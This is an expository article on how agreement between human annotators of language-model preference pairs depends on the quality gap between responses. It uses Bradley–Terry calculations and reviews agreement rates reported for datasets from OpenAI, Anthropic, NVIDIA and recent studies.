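# How annotator agreement depends on the quality gap between language-model responses

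## What agreement measures and why it should rise with the quality gap

Companies train and test language models partly by having people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Two people who read the same responses often pick differently. How often they agree depends on who they are, what instructions they follow, and how much the responses differ in quality. The choice is easy when one answer is clear and the other is garbled, but readers have little to go on when both are equally good.

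A dataset of summaries that OpenAI released in 2020 contains pairs of both sorts. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes two pairs that were each judged by 22 annotators. In the first, the original post was by someone planning a road trip across the United States who was unsure whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones. Both summaries included that question, and one also asked about the best route. The annotators split 11 to 11. In the second, the post was by someone dating a married man. One summary explained that he was separated but still lived with his wife, and that the writer's friends did not support the relationship. The other summary contained the confusing sentence "This is not what friends see when they look at me", and all 22 annotators rejected it.

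Gooding and Mansoor attribute the contrast to what they call the quality differential. We call it the *quality gap*, meaning how much better one response in a pair is than the other, however that is measured.

### From choices to reward models and AI judges

A *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built the OpenAI dataset of 64,832 such comparisons for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). For each Reddit post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the model they were training, older baselines and the post author's own summary. They recruited annotators through a freelancing site and two labelling companies and trained them on a shared set of examples. Annotators first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then compared the two and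 marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Most comparisons went to a single annotator because the team wanted as many labels as possible. About 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, and agreement can be measured only on shared questions like these.

A *reward model* turns the picks into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Training shows it both responses in a preference pair and adjusts it until the chosen one tends to score higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard quantity to minimise:

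loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With equal scores the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2 points, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The difference between the two scores is the *reward margin*. After training, the reward model replaces the annotators, and a further round of training (reinforcement learning) makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score highly. Developers usually check a reward model by its *single-label accuracy*, the share of pairs on which it picks the response that one annotator chose.

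An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better, or to score them. It needs written instructions, whereas a reward model needs preference pairs to learn from, although some developers also train models specifically for judging. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints the judging instructions for MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its comparison briefly, and end by choosing the first assistant, the second assistant, or a tie. It must not let the order or length of the responses influence its verdict. AI judges now do much of the comparing, mainly because human labels are expensive.

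### Counting agreement

The *agreement rate* is the share of response pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. When more than two people judge a pair, the rate is the share of all possible pairings of annotators that agree. Twenty-two annotators form 231 pairings. On the married-man summaries, all 231 agree. On the road-trip summaries, the annotators split 11 to 11 and each side forms 55 agreeing pairings, so 110 of the 231 agree, or 48%. That is close to the 50% expected from random guessing with two options and no ties. A rate of 60% is therefore only 10 percentage points above guessing.

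Ties complicate this picture. Many annotation schemes let people declare the responses equally good, so researchers have to decide what to do when one annotator calls a tie and the other does not. Stiennon and colleagues drop every comparison on which either party expressed indifference. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), in which experts ranked AI-written research reports with gold, silver and bronze medals, ties allowed, counts a tie against a clear choice as a disagreement. Agreement was 55.0% under this rule and 82.9% when the same judgements were scored under a more lenient one. The paper describes the lenient rule as half credit for a tie against a clear choice, but that cannot be quite right, since half credit on the remaining 45% of cases could raise the rate to 77.5% at most. Full credit would fit the figure. Either way, the treatment of ties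 changed the agreement rate by more than 25 points, so anyone comparing two published rates needs to check first how each one counted ties.

The number of labels matters for the same reason. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three annotators four possible labels for each pair. If all three had guessed at random, they would have agreed unanimously 6.25% of the time, compared with 25% if there had been two labels. They agreed unanimously on 39.18% of samples, and two of the three agreed on another 52.54%. On average, any two annotators agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That rate is respectable with four labels but would be poor with two, where guessing would produce 50% agreement.

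*Chance-corrected agreement* puts such figures on a common footing. It rescales agreement so that 0 is what chance gives and 1 is perfect:

corrected agreement = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate).

Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, estimates the chance rate of agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs and agree on 70. If each picks the left-hand response half of the time, chance would produce 50 agreements, and kappa is (70 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.40. If each instead picks the left-hand response 80% of the time, chance would produce 68 agreements (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and kappa falls to (70 − 68)/(100 − 68) ≈ 0.06.

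The same set of judgements can look mediocre or excellent depending on the statistic. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each checked roughly 100 verdicts by an AI judge. Kappa was 0.657, 0.627 and 0.646 respectively. Excluding comparisons that either the judge or the speaker called a tie, the two agreed 88 to 93% of the time. The paper concludes that the disagreement is confined to the boundary between a tie and a win. Most of it does seem to be there, but this slightly overstates the case, since the judge and the speaker still picked opposite winners in 7 to 12% of the comparisons that neither called a tie.

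### Stand-ins for the quality gap

Researchers cannot measure the quality gap directly, which is why they need annotators. They estimate it with one of several proxies, each of which can be inaccurate in a different way.

The easiest indicator of the quality gap to obtain is which models wrote the responses. A large recent model against a small old one should produce wide gaps on average, and two responses from a single model should produce narrow ones, but this may not hold on a particular prompt. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined votes from LMArena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two models, and used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were more likely than usual on the easiest questions (a risk ratio of 1.37, where 1 would mean no difference) and on the most objective ones (1.35). This is probably because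 almost any model can answer a very easy question, so a strong model and a weak one give equally good responses.

*Preference strength* is an annotator's own rating of how much better the chosen response is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, offered five choices: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. Such a rating is useful because it applies to the specific pair being compared. However, the same person gives the choice and the strength at the same moment, and people differ in how readily they say "much". A confidence scale like the one at OpenAI is similar, though an annotator can be quite certain that a response is only slightly better. Developers often discard the ratings before training and keep only which response won.

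A trained reward model can compute the *reward margin* for any pair without further human annotation. But the margin is an estimate learned from annotators' choices, so it reflects their habits, and a point on one reward model's scale may not equal a point on another's.

Finally, the quality gap can be measured as the *difference in win rate or human rating*. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) defines the preference margin as p − 1/2, where p is the probability, excluding ties, that a randomly chosen person prefers one model's response to the other's. A model that wins 56% of its decisive comparisons has a margin of 0.06. With ratings, annotators grade each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and the gap is the difference between the grades. Win rates summarise many prompts, so they describe a pair of models better than they describe any one preference pair.

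### The Bradley–Terry curve

The usual link between a quality gap and human choice is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has some positive strength, and the chance that it beats another is its share of their combined strength. With strengths of 3 and 1, the stronger response wins three times out of four. If one measures quality as the logarithm of strength, the formula depends only on the difference between the two responses:

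p = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)),

where p is the chance that an annotator picks the better response. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. A gap of 0 makes the choice a coin flip, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by e, about 2.7. The absolute level drops out, so two superb responses and two dreadful ones with the same gap should divide annotators equally. The loss for reward models given above is this formula in disguise. Minimising it amounts to finding the scores that make the observed picks most probable, so a well-fitted reward margin is an estimate of the gap.

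The formula does not allow for ties. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) handles them by counting each tie as one win for each response, and mentions a fuller extension by Rao and Kupper (1967), in which a response wins outright only if its advantage exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, annotators would call a tie on 24% of pairs with no gap and on 5% of pairs with a gap of 3. Lee finds a similar pattern in real votes, with ties concentrated where preference margins are small. Discarding ties therefore removes mostly close pairs, so agreement looks higher on the remaining pairs than on the full set.

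Now let two annotators judge the same pair independently, each picking the better response with probability p. Both pick the better one with probability p × p. Both pick the worse one with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). They agree in either case, so their agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)².

Writing p as 1/2 plus a margin and multiplying out, the middle terms cancel and leave

A = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)².

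| Quality gap | Chance of picking the better response (p) | Agreement rate of two annotators (A) | Chance-corrected agreement (2A − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Agreement stays below p and rises slowly at first because of the square in the formula. A gap of 0.5 raises p to 0.62 but agreement only to 0.53. When p is slightly above one half, the two annotators both pick the better response more often but both pick the worse one less often, and the loss almost cancels the gain. For small gaps, agreement is roughly 1/2 + gap²/8, so halving a small gap removes three quarters of the agreement above chance. The curve is steepest at a gap of about 1.3, where two annotators agree two thirds of the time, and it flattens again as agreement approaches 100%.

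The last column of the table assumes that annotators favour neither side of the screen, so the chance rate is 50%. The values in that column rise with the gap, as the raw rate does. Chance correction removes the agreement that guessing would produce, but it does not adjust for how many pairs are close in quality. Excellent annotators can therefore have a low kappa if the dataset contains many close pairs.

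The two OpenAI examples fit the curve. With no gap, the most likely split among 22 annotators is 11 to 11, which would happen about 17% of the time. With a gap of 1, it would happen about 1% of the time. The chance of a unanimous 22 to 0 vote is 6% with a gap of 2 and 34% with a gap of 3. The married-man summaries were therefore probably at least 3 units apart, though the gap could be somewhat smaller, because Gooding and Mansoor chose them as a striking case.

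Lee shows that the information in a single judgement also grows with the square of the preference margin, so the number of judgements needed to tell two models apart grows as the inverse square of the margin. With a win rate of 56%, it takes about 731 decisive votes to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Two annotators judging a pair with p = 0.56 would agree 50.7% of the time, barely better than chance, although one response is better.

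### What a dataset's overall rate averages

A published agreement rate is the average height of the curve over pairs with many different gaps. If annotators behave exactly as in the table, they will agree 76% of the time on a dataset in which half of the pairs have a gap of 1 and half have a gap of 3. On a dataset with nine pairs at a gap of 1 for every pair at a gap of 3, the same annotators will agree 64% of the time. The rate is lower only because the mix of pairs has changed, since the annotators are equally skilled and careful in both cases.

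A model's win rate is also a poor measure of the typical quality gap. Suppose one model is much better at poetry and another is much better at code, and a test has equal numbers of each. Each model wins half of the votes, so the overall preference margin is zero. But if p is 0.95 on every pair, in favour of one model or the other, annotators still agree 91% of the time. The formula squares each pair's margin before averaging, so the overall win rate gives only a lower bound on the agreement rate.

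So far the annotators have all had the same eye for quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, let their ability vary as well. They assume that the true gap exists and that the chance of a correct pick rises with it from 50% towards 100%, since people find it harder to tell similar things apart. They then add a number β for the annotator's ability:

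chance of a correct pick = 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)).

At β = 0 the annotator guesses, and as β grows without limit, the annotator stops making mistakes. Only the product of ability (β) and gap matters, so an annotator with β = 2 and a gap of 1 does as well as one with β = 1 and a gap of 2: each picks correctly 88% of the time and agrees with an equally able colleague 79% of the time. With β = 0.5 and a gap of 1, those figures fall to 62% and 53%. You therefore can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether the annotators were careless or the responses were close. Separating the two requires changing either the annotators or the pairs while keeping the other fixed.

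Sun and colleagues also average over pairs. They assume that one model writes both responses and that response quality follows a bell curve. If the gap, multiplied by β, has a variance of 1, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. This rises to 72.5% at a variance of 2, 77.8% at 4, and 84.3% at 10. (The paper attributes these percentages to the variance of each response's quality, but they match the variance of the gap between two responses, which is twice as large.) By the agreement formula, two annotators agree about 59% of the time at a variance of 1 and about 78% at a variance of 10. In this model, a developer who wants cleaner labels can interchangeably hire better annotators or show them more varied responses.

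Sun and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. They then paired the two middle-ranked responses, the best and the worst, or two drawn at random. The random pairs had about the same average score difference as the middle-ranked pairs. This result relies on a reward model's scores and fairly small language models, but it suggests that the usual way of collecting preference pairs, sampling two responses from one model, often gives annotators responses that are close in quality.

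### Three assumptions behind the numbers

Agreement should rise with the gap under any rule in which people pick the better response more reliably as the gap widens, because A increases as p moves further above one half. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses a normal curve where Bradley and Terry use a logistic one, gives slightly different values but the same rise. The exact values in the table also depend on annotators being equally able, making independent errors, and sharing one scale of quality.

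Unequal ability is the easiest problem to correct for. If two annotators have different margins, the product of their margins replaces the squared margin in the formula. An expert who picks correctly 95% of the time agrees with someone who guesses at random 50% of the time, however wide the quality gap. A few inattentive workers can therefore flatten the whole agreement curve. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by comparing each annotator's picks with the researchers' own, and they dismissed the lowest performers.

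If two annotators tend to make the same mistakes, however, agreement exceeds the formula by twice the covariance of their errors. Two people who always pick the longer response will agree perfectly even on pairs with no quality gap. The warnings about length and order in the MT-Bench instructions target such shortcuts, which an AI judge can share with a person or another AI judge. High agreement then reflects the annotators' common habits and provides little evidence about the responses.

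The source of the randomness in human choice is also unclear. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, each annotator adds a fixed personal bias to the true quality and then chooses consistently, so the only randomness is in which annotator is asked. They point out that the same formula follows if the quality is fixed and each annotator's judgment fluctuates. The two accounts predict different results when one person judges the same pair twice. A person with a fixed bias should make the same choice every time, while fluctuating judgment should make them match their earlier choice only about as often as they match an equally able annotator's.

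In a small test reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants made 75 choices again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. Fixed biases would probably have produced a higher rate, even with switches to "about the same" counted as changes. Participants repeated their preference in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better" (73.9%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%). The curve predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few choices, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

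The assumption most likely to fail is that annotators share a scale of quality. The five experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues also graded research reports on separate qualities, which showed what drove each expert's overall ranking. One expert's preferences tracked relevance and coverage of the question most closely, while another put much more weight on whether the cited sources supported the claims. If a report covers everything but cites badly, these two experts perceive different gaps between it and another report, and they may disagree about which is better. Single-label accuracy also suffers, because a reward model that gives each response one score cannot match both experts. The *accuracy ceiling* is the highest single-label accuracy that any predictor could reach, given that annotators differ. In the extreme case, a *diverging pair*, annotators hold clear but opposite preferences,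 and they can split 11 to 11 even though the two responses are plainly different.

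## Agreement rates reported for preference datasets

When annotators choose between two responses, most published agreement rates fall between 60% and 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to a quality gap between 1.0 and 1.8 if every pair in a dataset has the same gap. The published rates come from different annotators, instructions and ways of counting agreement, so annotator skill is often not the reason one dataset has a higher rate than another.

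### The first OpenAI and Anthropic datasets

OpenAI's early experiments gave annotators a harder task than later ones did. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had them pick the best of four texts, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The tasks included continuing a passage from a book in a happy tone and summarising Reddit posts. The labelling company Scale AI supplied the annotators and gave 5% of the questions to five of them each. Two of the researchers later answered 100 of those questions themselves. The researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time on the happy continuations and 61% on the summaries, while the hired annotators agreed with each other only 38% and 46% of the time. (The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators. The more detailed table in its appendix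 has 44% and 38% for that comparison, and is probably right.)

Ziegler and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the task. All four summaries may be flawed, for example one inaccurate and another incomplete, and even careful annotators will weigh those flaws differently. The researchers also suspect that some annotators took a shortcut by checking whether a summary copied from the post, since copied sentences are rarely wrong.

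For the 2020 summary dataset, Stiennon and colleagues switched to two options and worked much more closely with the annotators, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data. On pairs the researchers had also labelled, mostly of summaries from one small model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time. The difference between those two rates could easily be chance, because the margins are single standard errors.

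Chance correction allows a rough comparison with 2019. The researchers' agreement on Reddit summaries barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46, while the annotators' rose from 0.28 to 0.44. The closer supervision therefore probably taught annotators the researchers' standard without making the task itself any clearer. (The comparison is rough because picking the best of four is a different task, and the summaries came from different models.)

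Agreement in the same project also depended on the procedure. Researchers who discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time, but their judgements were no longer independent, so this rate is not comparable with the others. The majority choice of three annotators matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. Under the agreement formula, the majority could match the researchers at most 78% of the time if the annotators were equally able. Rates in this project also ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the annotator and the difficulty of the comparison.

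OpenAI next collected preferences on general requests, mostly ones that customers had sent to its models, to train InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs. These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data, and they agreed with each other 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time. The difference is more than two standard errors. If screening raised agreement, the first group should have agreed more, but the second group may have seen easier comparisons.

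Anthropic's 2022 dataset has the lowest two-option agreement rate of the early projects, about 63% between researchers and crowdworkers. The workers held open-ended conversations with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate part of the dataset, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic let the workers follow their own intuitions and vetted them by their writing quality, but did not check whether their choices matched anyone else's.

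The 63% agreement rate is low even though Anthropic left out every comparison where the worker gave the weakest available preference, which should have removed many close pairs. One likely cause is that the rate compares two groups who had never settled on a common standard. For example, Anthropic did not expect the workers to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links. The sample of about 320 comparisons may also have been unusually hard, since Anthropic's reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

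In the table below, the last column assumes that guessing annotators use each option equally often.

| Dataset | Who is compared | Options and ties | Filtering | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two researchers | Best of four | None | 61–62% | 0.48–0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Two annotators | Best of four | Poor annotators removed | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
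| Ziegler and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | Best of four | Poor annotators removed | 38–44% | 0.17–0.25 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Two annotators | Two, indifference excluded | Poor annotators removed | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, one model's summaries | Researcher and annotator | Two, indifference excluded | Poor annotators removed | 77% ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, one model's summaries | Two researchers | Two, indifference excluded | None | 73% ± 4% | 0.46 |
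| InstructGPT | Two screened annotators | Rankings, counting of ties unclear | None | 72.6% ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Two unscreened annotators | Rankings, counting of ties unclear | None | 77.3% ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic | Researcher and crowdworker | Two, no ties | Weakest preferences removed | About 63% | 0.26 |

### What ties and chance do to the number

MT-Bench, a test of chat models, shows the effect of ties most clearly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. The models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant, so many pairs must have had a wide quality gap. Voters could declare a tie but were asked to do so sparingly. On the first part of each question, two voters agreed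 63% of the time, or 81% with ties excluded. On the second part, the rates were 67% and 82%.

The first-turn agreement rates are based on 721 pairs of votes when ties are included and 479 when they are excluded. Together, the rates and counts imply that both voters picked the same winner in roughly 390 pairs, both called a tie in 65, only one called a tie in 175, and they picked opposite winners in 90, or one pair in eight. So about two thirds of the disagreements were over whether there was a winner.

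Excluding ties also raises the agreement rate expected from guessing, from 33% with three verdicts to 50% with two. Corrected for this, agreement rises from 0.45 to 0.62. If the corrected figure had stayed at 0.45, the raw rate would still have risen to 72%. About half of the 18-point increase in the raw rate therefore comes from the higher chance of agreeing by guessing, and the rest from removing comparisons on which at least one annotator saw no clear winner.

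A reanalysis of the same votes appears to show an even larger effect of chance correction. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports a human "accuracy" of 82.7% but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.478 for the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human votes. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that accuracy is inflated because it ignores chance agreement.

That is only part of the explanation, because their accuracy compares each vote with the majority vote, to which it may have contributed. If three people vote A, A and B, two of the three votes match the majority, but only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees. Zheng and colleagues had already found 81% agreement with the majority on first turns and 83% on second turns, ties included, against 63% and 67% between two individual voters. Comparing each vote with another individual's instead of the majority's therefore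 lowers the figure from about 0.83 to 0.65, and correcting for chance lowers it to about 0.48. The close match with alpha is partly luck, since Haldar and Hockenmaier used a version that treats a tie as halfway between a win for one response and a win for the other. Still, each step accounts for about half of the drop.

Some projects don't let annotators mark a tie. Annotators who see no difference must then choose a response more or less at random, and their disagreements stay in the data. This makes the agreement rate lower than it would be for the same pairs with ties excluded, even though chance agreement is 50% in both cases.

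### How filtering produces high agreement

The highest published agreement rates come from datasets whose makers selected labels that agree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of this selection for an NVIDIA dataset. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero because the team wanted them to look for small differences. Annotators could also reject both responses as invalid.

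The agreement statistic is a weighted version of Cohen's kappa that takes preference strength into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − D/E.

D is the average squared difference between two annotators' labels for the same pair, and E is the average squared difference expected by chance. Labels of −3 and 3 have a squared difference of 36, nine times that of labels of −1 and 1.

Weighted kappa on the raw labels was 0.489. Because weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, it can be used to estimate how often two annotators pick the same response. If preferences roughly follow a bell curve, that probability is 1/2 + arcsin(0.489)/π, or about 66%, which is well within the usual range.

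The team then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the pair if those three spanned more than two points. In the paper's example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 become −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is discarded. This step removed 10% of the pairs, and weighted kappa rose to 0.843. Finally, the team averaged the three labels, rounded to the nearest whole number, and dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose result was zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, and 7,118 pairs were left, about 70% of the original number.

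Wang and colleagues see the rise as a sign that removing outliers improves agreement, and they call the final data reliable. But keeping the most similar labels would raise agreement even if the labels were random. If five annotators chose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three would choose the same response, so the three most similar labels would always agree perfectly. Keeping the three most similar labels raises agreement less on a six-point scale, and it has no effect on pairs with only three annotators.

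The last step also removes every remaining pair whose annotators disagree about the winner. The scale has no zero, so three labels that span at most two points can disagree about the winner only if they are a mixture of −1 and 1. Such a mixture averages one third or minus one third, which rounds to zero, so the last step removes the pair. The agreement rate on the winner in the final dataset is therefore 100% by construction, and the 0.878 falls short of 1 only because annotators differ on how much better the winner is. This filtering may be sensible for training data, but the resulting agreement rate doesn't measure how often two people would agree on a new pair.

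*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's next dataset, which is much larger, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The dataset adds programming, science and 13 languages other than English, and the annotators for these needed relevant degrees, work experience or language skills. The team again kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed pairs where those labels spanned more than two points, after which weighted kappa was 0.890. Because this figure includes neutral pairs, it is better compared with the earlier dataset's 0.843 than with the 0.878 that the paper lists beside it.

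Even that increase does not show that people agree more than before, because both figures describe labels that the team had selected for agreement. Weighted kappa also depends on how widely the labels are spread, because a wider spread raises E. Annotators of the newer dataset gave strong preferences more often, and the standard deviation of the overall preferences rose from 1.72 to 1.95. If E is twice the square of the standard deviation, the average squared disagreement between two annotators fell only slightly, from about 0.93 to 0.84. Had it not fallen, the wider spread alone would have raised kappa from 0.843 to about 0.878, which is most of the increase.

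The multilingual part of the newer dataset has the lowest kappa, 0.857, but its annotators probably disagreed no more than the others. By the same calculation, their average squared disagreement was about 0.83, compared with 0.87 for the general English part, whose kappa was 0.896. The multilingual annotators came from a different company and gave more cautious ratings, so their kappa is probably lower because they used less of the scale. Since the newer dataset always pairs responses from two different models, some of the stronger preferences may reflect wider quality gaps.

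### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Large datasets are of limited use for testing whether people agree more about recent models, because many lack the information needed to check. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets that would show how much the choice of annotators matters and had to discard two of four candidates. One had a single annotator per conversation, and the other, HelpSteer2, contained combined scores that didn't identify who gave them.

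Filtering can also go in the opposite direction from NVIDIA's. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed AI-written research reports with obvious errors or muddled citations and kept the best two for each question, because they thought easy comparisons would teach a model less. They then asked 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare the two long reports for each of more than 5,000 questions. Experts will probably agree less often on such pairs than on unfiltered ones.

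The recent rates come mostly from smaller studies of special kinds of response. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters chose between two responses, and the three pairs of raters agreed 61.2%, 49.1% and 62.6% of the time. The paper notes that the pair that agreed least also differed most in age, sex and mental health history. With only three raters, that could easily be a coincidence.

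Studies that count a tie as a separate verdict report lower raw agreement rates. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest, and the other five agreed with each other about 56% of the time. In 63% of their disagreements, one person chose a tie and the other chose a winner, almost the same share as on MT-Bench. The reported Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47, whereas calculating chance agreement from three equally likely verdicts gives 0.34. The reported value is probably higher because the paper coded each verdict as one of six models or a tie. Using seven labels lowers the estimate of chance agreement, although only three verdicts are possible for any one pair.

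The rates given earlier, 57% for *SocialArena* and 55% for the study by Hwang and colleagues, are similar. Jha found a lower rate in MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. The two experts gave the same verdict 49.9% of the time.

Annotators can also agree within their own group but disagree with another group, so an agreement rate measured within one group is a poor guide to how well its choices would match another's. On 2,885 of the MultiPref comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. These should have been among the easier comparisons, but the experts' verdict still differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of them, and the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

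| Dataset | Who is compared | Options and ties | Filtering | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, first turn | Two voters | Two and a tie | None | 63% | 0.45 |
| Zheng and colleagues, first turn | Two voters | Two, ties excluded | None | 81% | 0.62 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Two annotators | Forced choice with strength | None | – | 0.489 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Two annotators | Forced choice with strength | Outlying labels and wide disagreements removed | – | 0.843 (weighted) |
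| HelpSteer2-Preference | Two annotators | Forced choice with strength | Neutral pairs also removed | 100% on the winner | 0.878 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Two annotators | Forced choice with strength | Outlying labels and wide disagreements removed | – | 0.890 (weighted) |
| MultiPref, in Jha | Two experts | Two and a tie | None | 49.9% | 0.25 |
| *AttuneBench* | Two raters | Two | None | 57.6% | 0.15 |
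| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | Two annotators | Two and a tie | One annotator removed | 56% | 0.34 |
| *SocialArena* | Two annotators | Four labels | None | 57% | 0.42 |

For unfiltered data, 60 to 75% is still a reasonable guess for raw agreement when annotators choose between two options. This range corresponds to chance-corrected agreement of 0.20 to 0.50, and the unweighted chance-corrected figures from 2026 lie between 0.15 and 0.42. When ties count as a separate verdict, a raw rate of 50 to 60% is normal and does not mean that the annotators were worse. The evidence is thin, because the table's only two-option rate from 2026 comes from *AttuneBench* and falls just below the range. These figures do not suggest that people agree more about recent models' responses than they did about Reddit summaries in 2020. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is no reason to expect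 more agreement, because better models improve both responses and may leave the gap unchanged. People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested reward models only on pairs rated "much better" because participants changed their minds so often about "slightly better" pairs.

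## Agreement on easy and hard comparisons

In most of the few studies that have checked, people agree more often when one response is clearly better. Agreement is typically 10 to 15 percentage points higher on clearer comparisons than on closer ones. Most of these studies are small. To tell which pairs are clear, some researchers go by who wrote the responses, and others by how strongly an annotator preferred one of them.

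### Pairs sorted by who wrote the responses

When Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared summaries of Reddit posts, they agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. The hardest were between two summaries from the same model, which the team had already trained with reinforcement learning. The easiest were between a summary from an earlier baseline model and one written by a person. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to quality gaps of about 1.2 and 2.1, if every pair in a group has the same gap. Stiennon and colleagues give both rates as approximations, without margins of error.

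After discussing comparisons, the researchers agreed 95% of the time, a higher rate than on the easiest pairs. Many of their disagreements may therefore have come from details that one person had missed, although some researchers may have deferred to a colleague.

The hired annotators' agreement with the researchers ranged from 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, so it reflects both skill and difficulty. The researchers agreed with each other 65 to 80% of the time, which is better evidence about difficulty because it does not combine weak annotators with hard pairs. Skill seems to have mattered little on the hardest pairs, where even the least proficient annotators matched the researchers about as often as the researchers matched each other.

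Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often annotators agreed when one model had written both summaries. The rate was 68.6% ± 1.7% for a small baseline model, 70.8% ± 2.6% for a larger one, and 60.4% ± 5.9% for the larger model after reinforcement learning. The last figure fits the researchers' experience that such pairs are the hardest to compare, but it is only about 1.6 standard errors below the 70.8%. The two baseline rates are only slightly below the 72% for the whole training set, which is less surprising given that about two fifths of the training pairs also had both summaries from one model.

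In another test, the team created the quality gap deliberately. Annotators edited existing summaries to improve them, and different annotators then compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. They preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time. The agreement formula implies that two people judging such a pair independently would agree at least 75% of the time. Length seems to have helped, because annotators preferred 88.6% of the edits that made a summary longer but only 76.2% of those that made it shorter.

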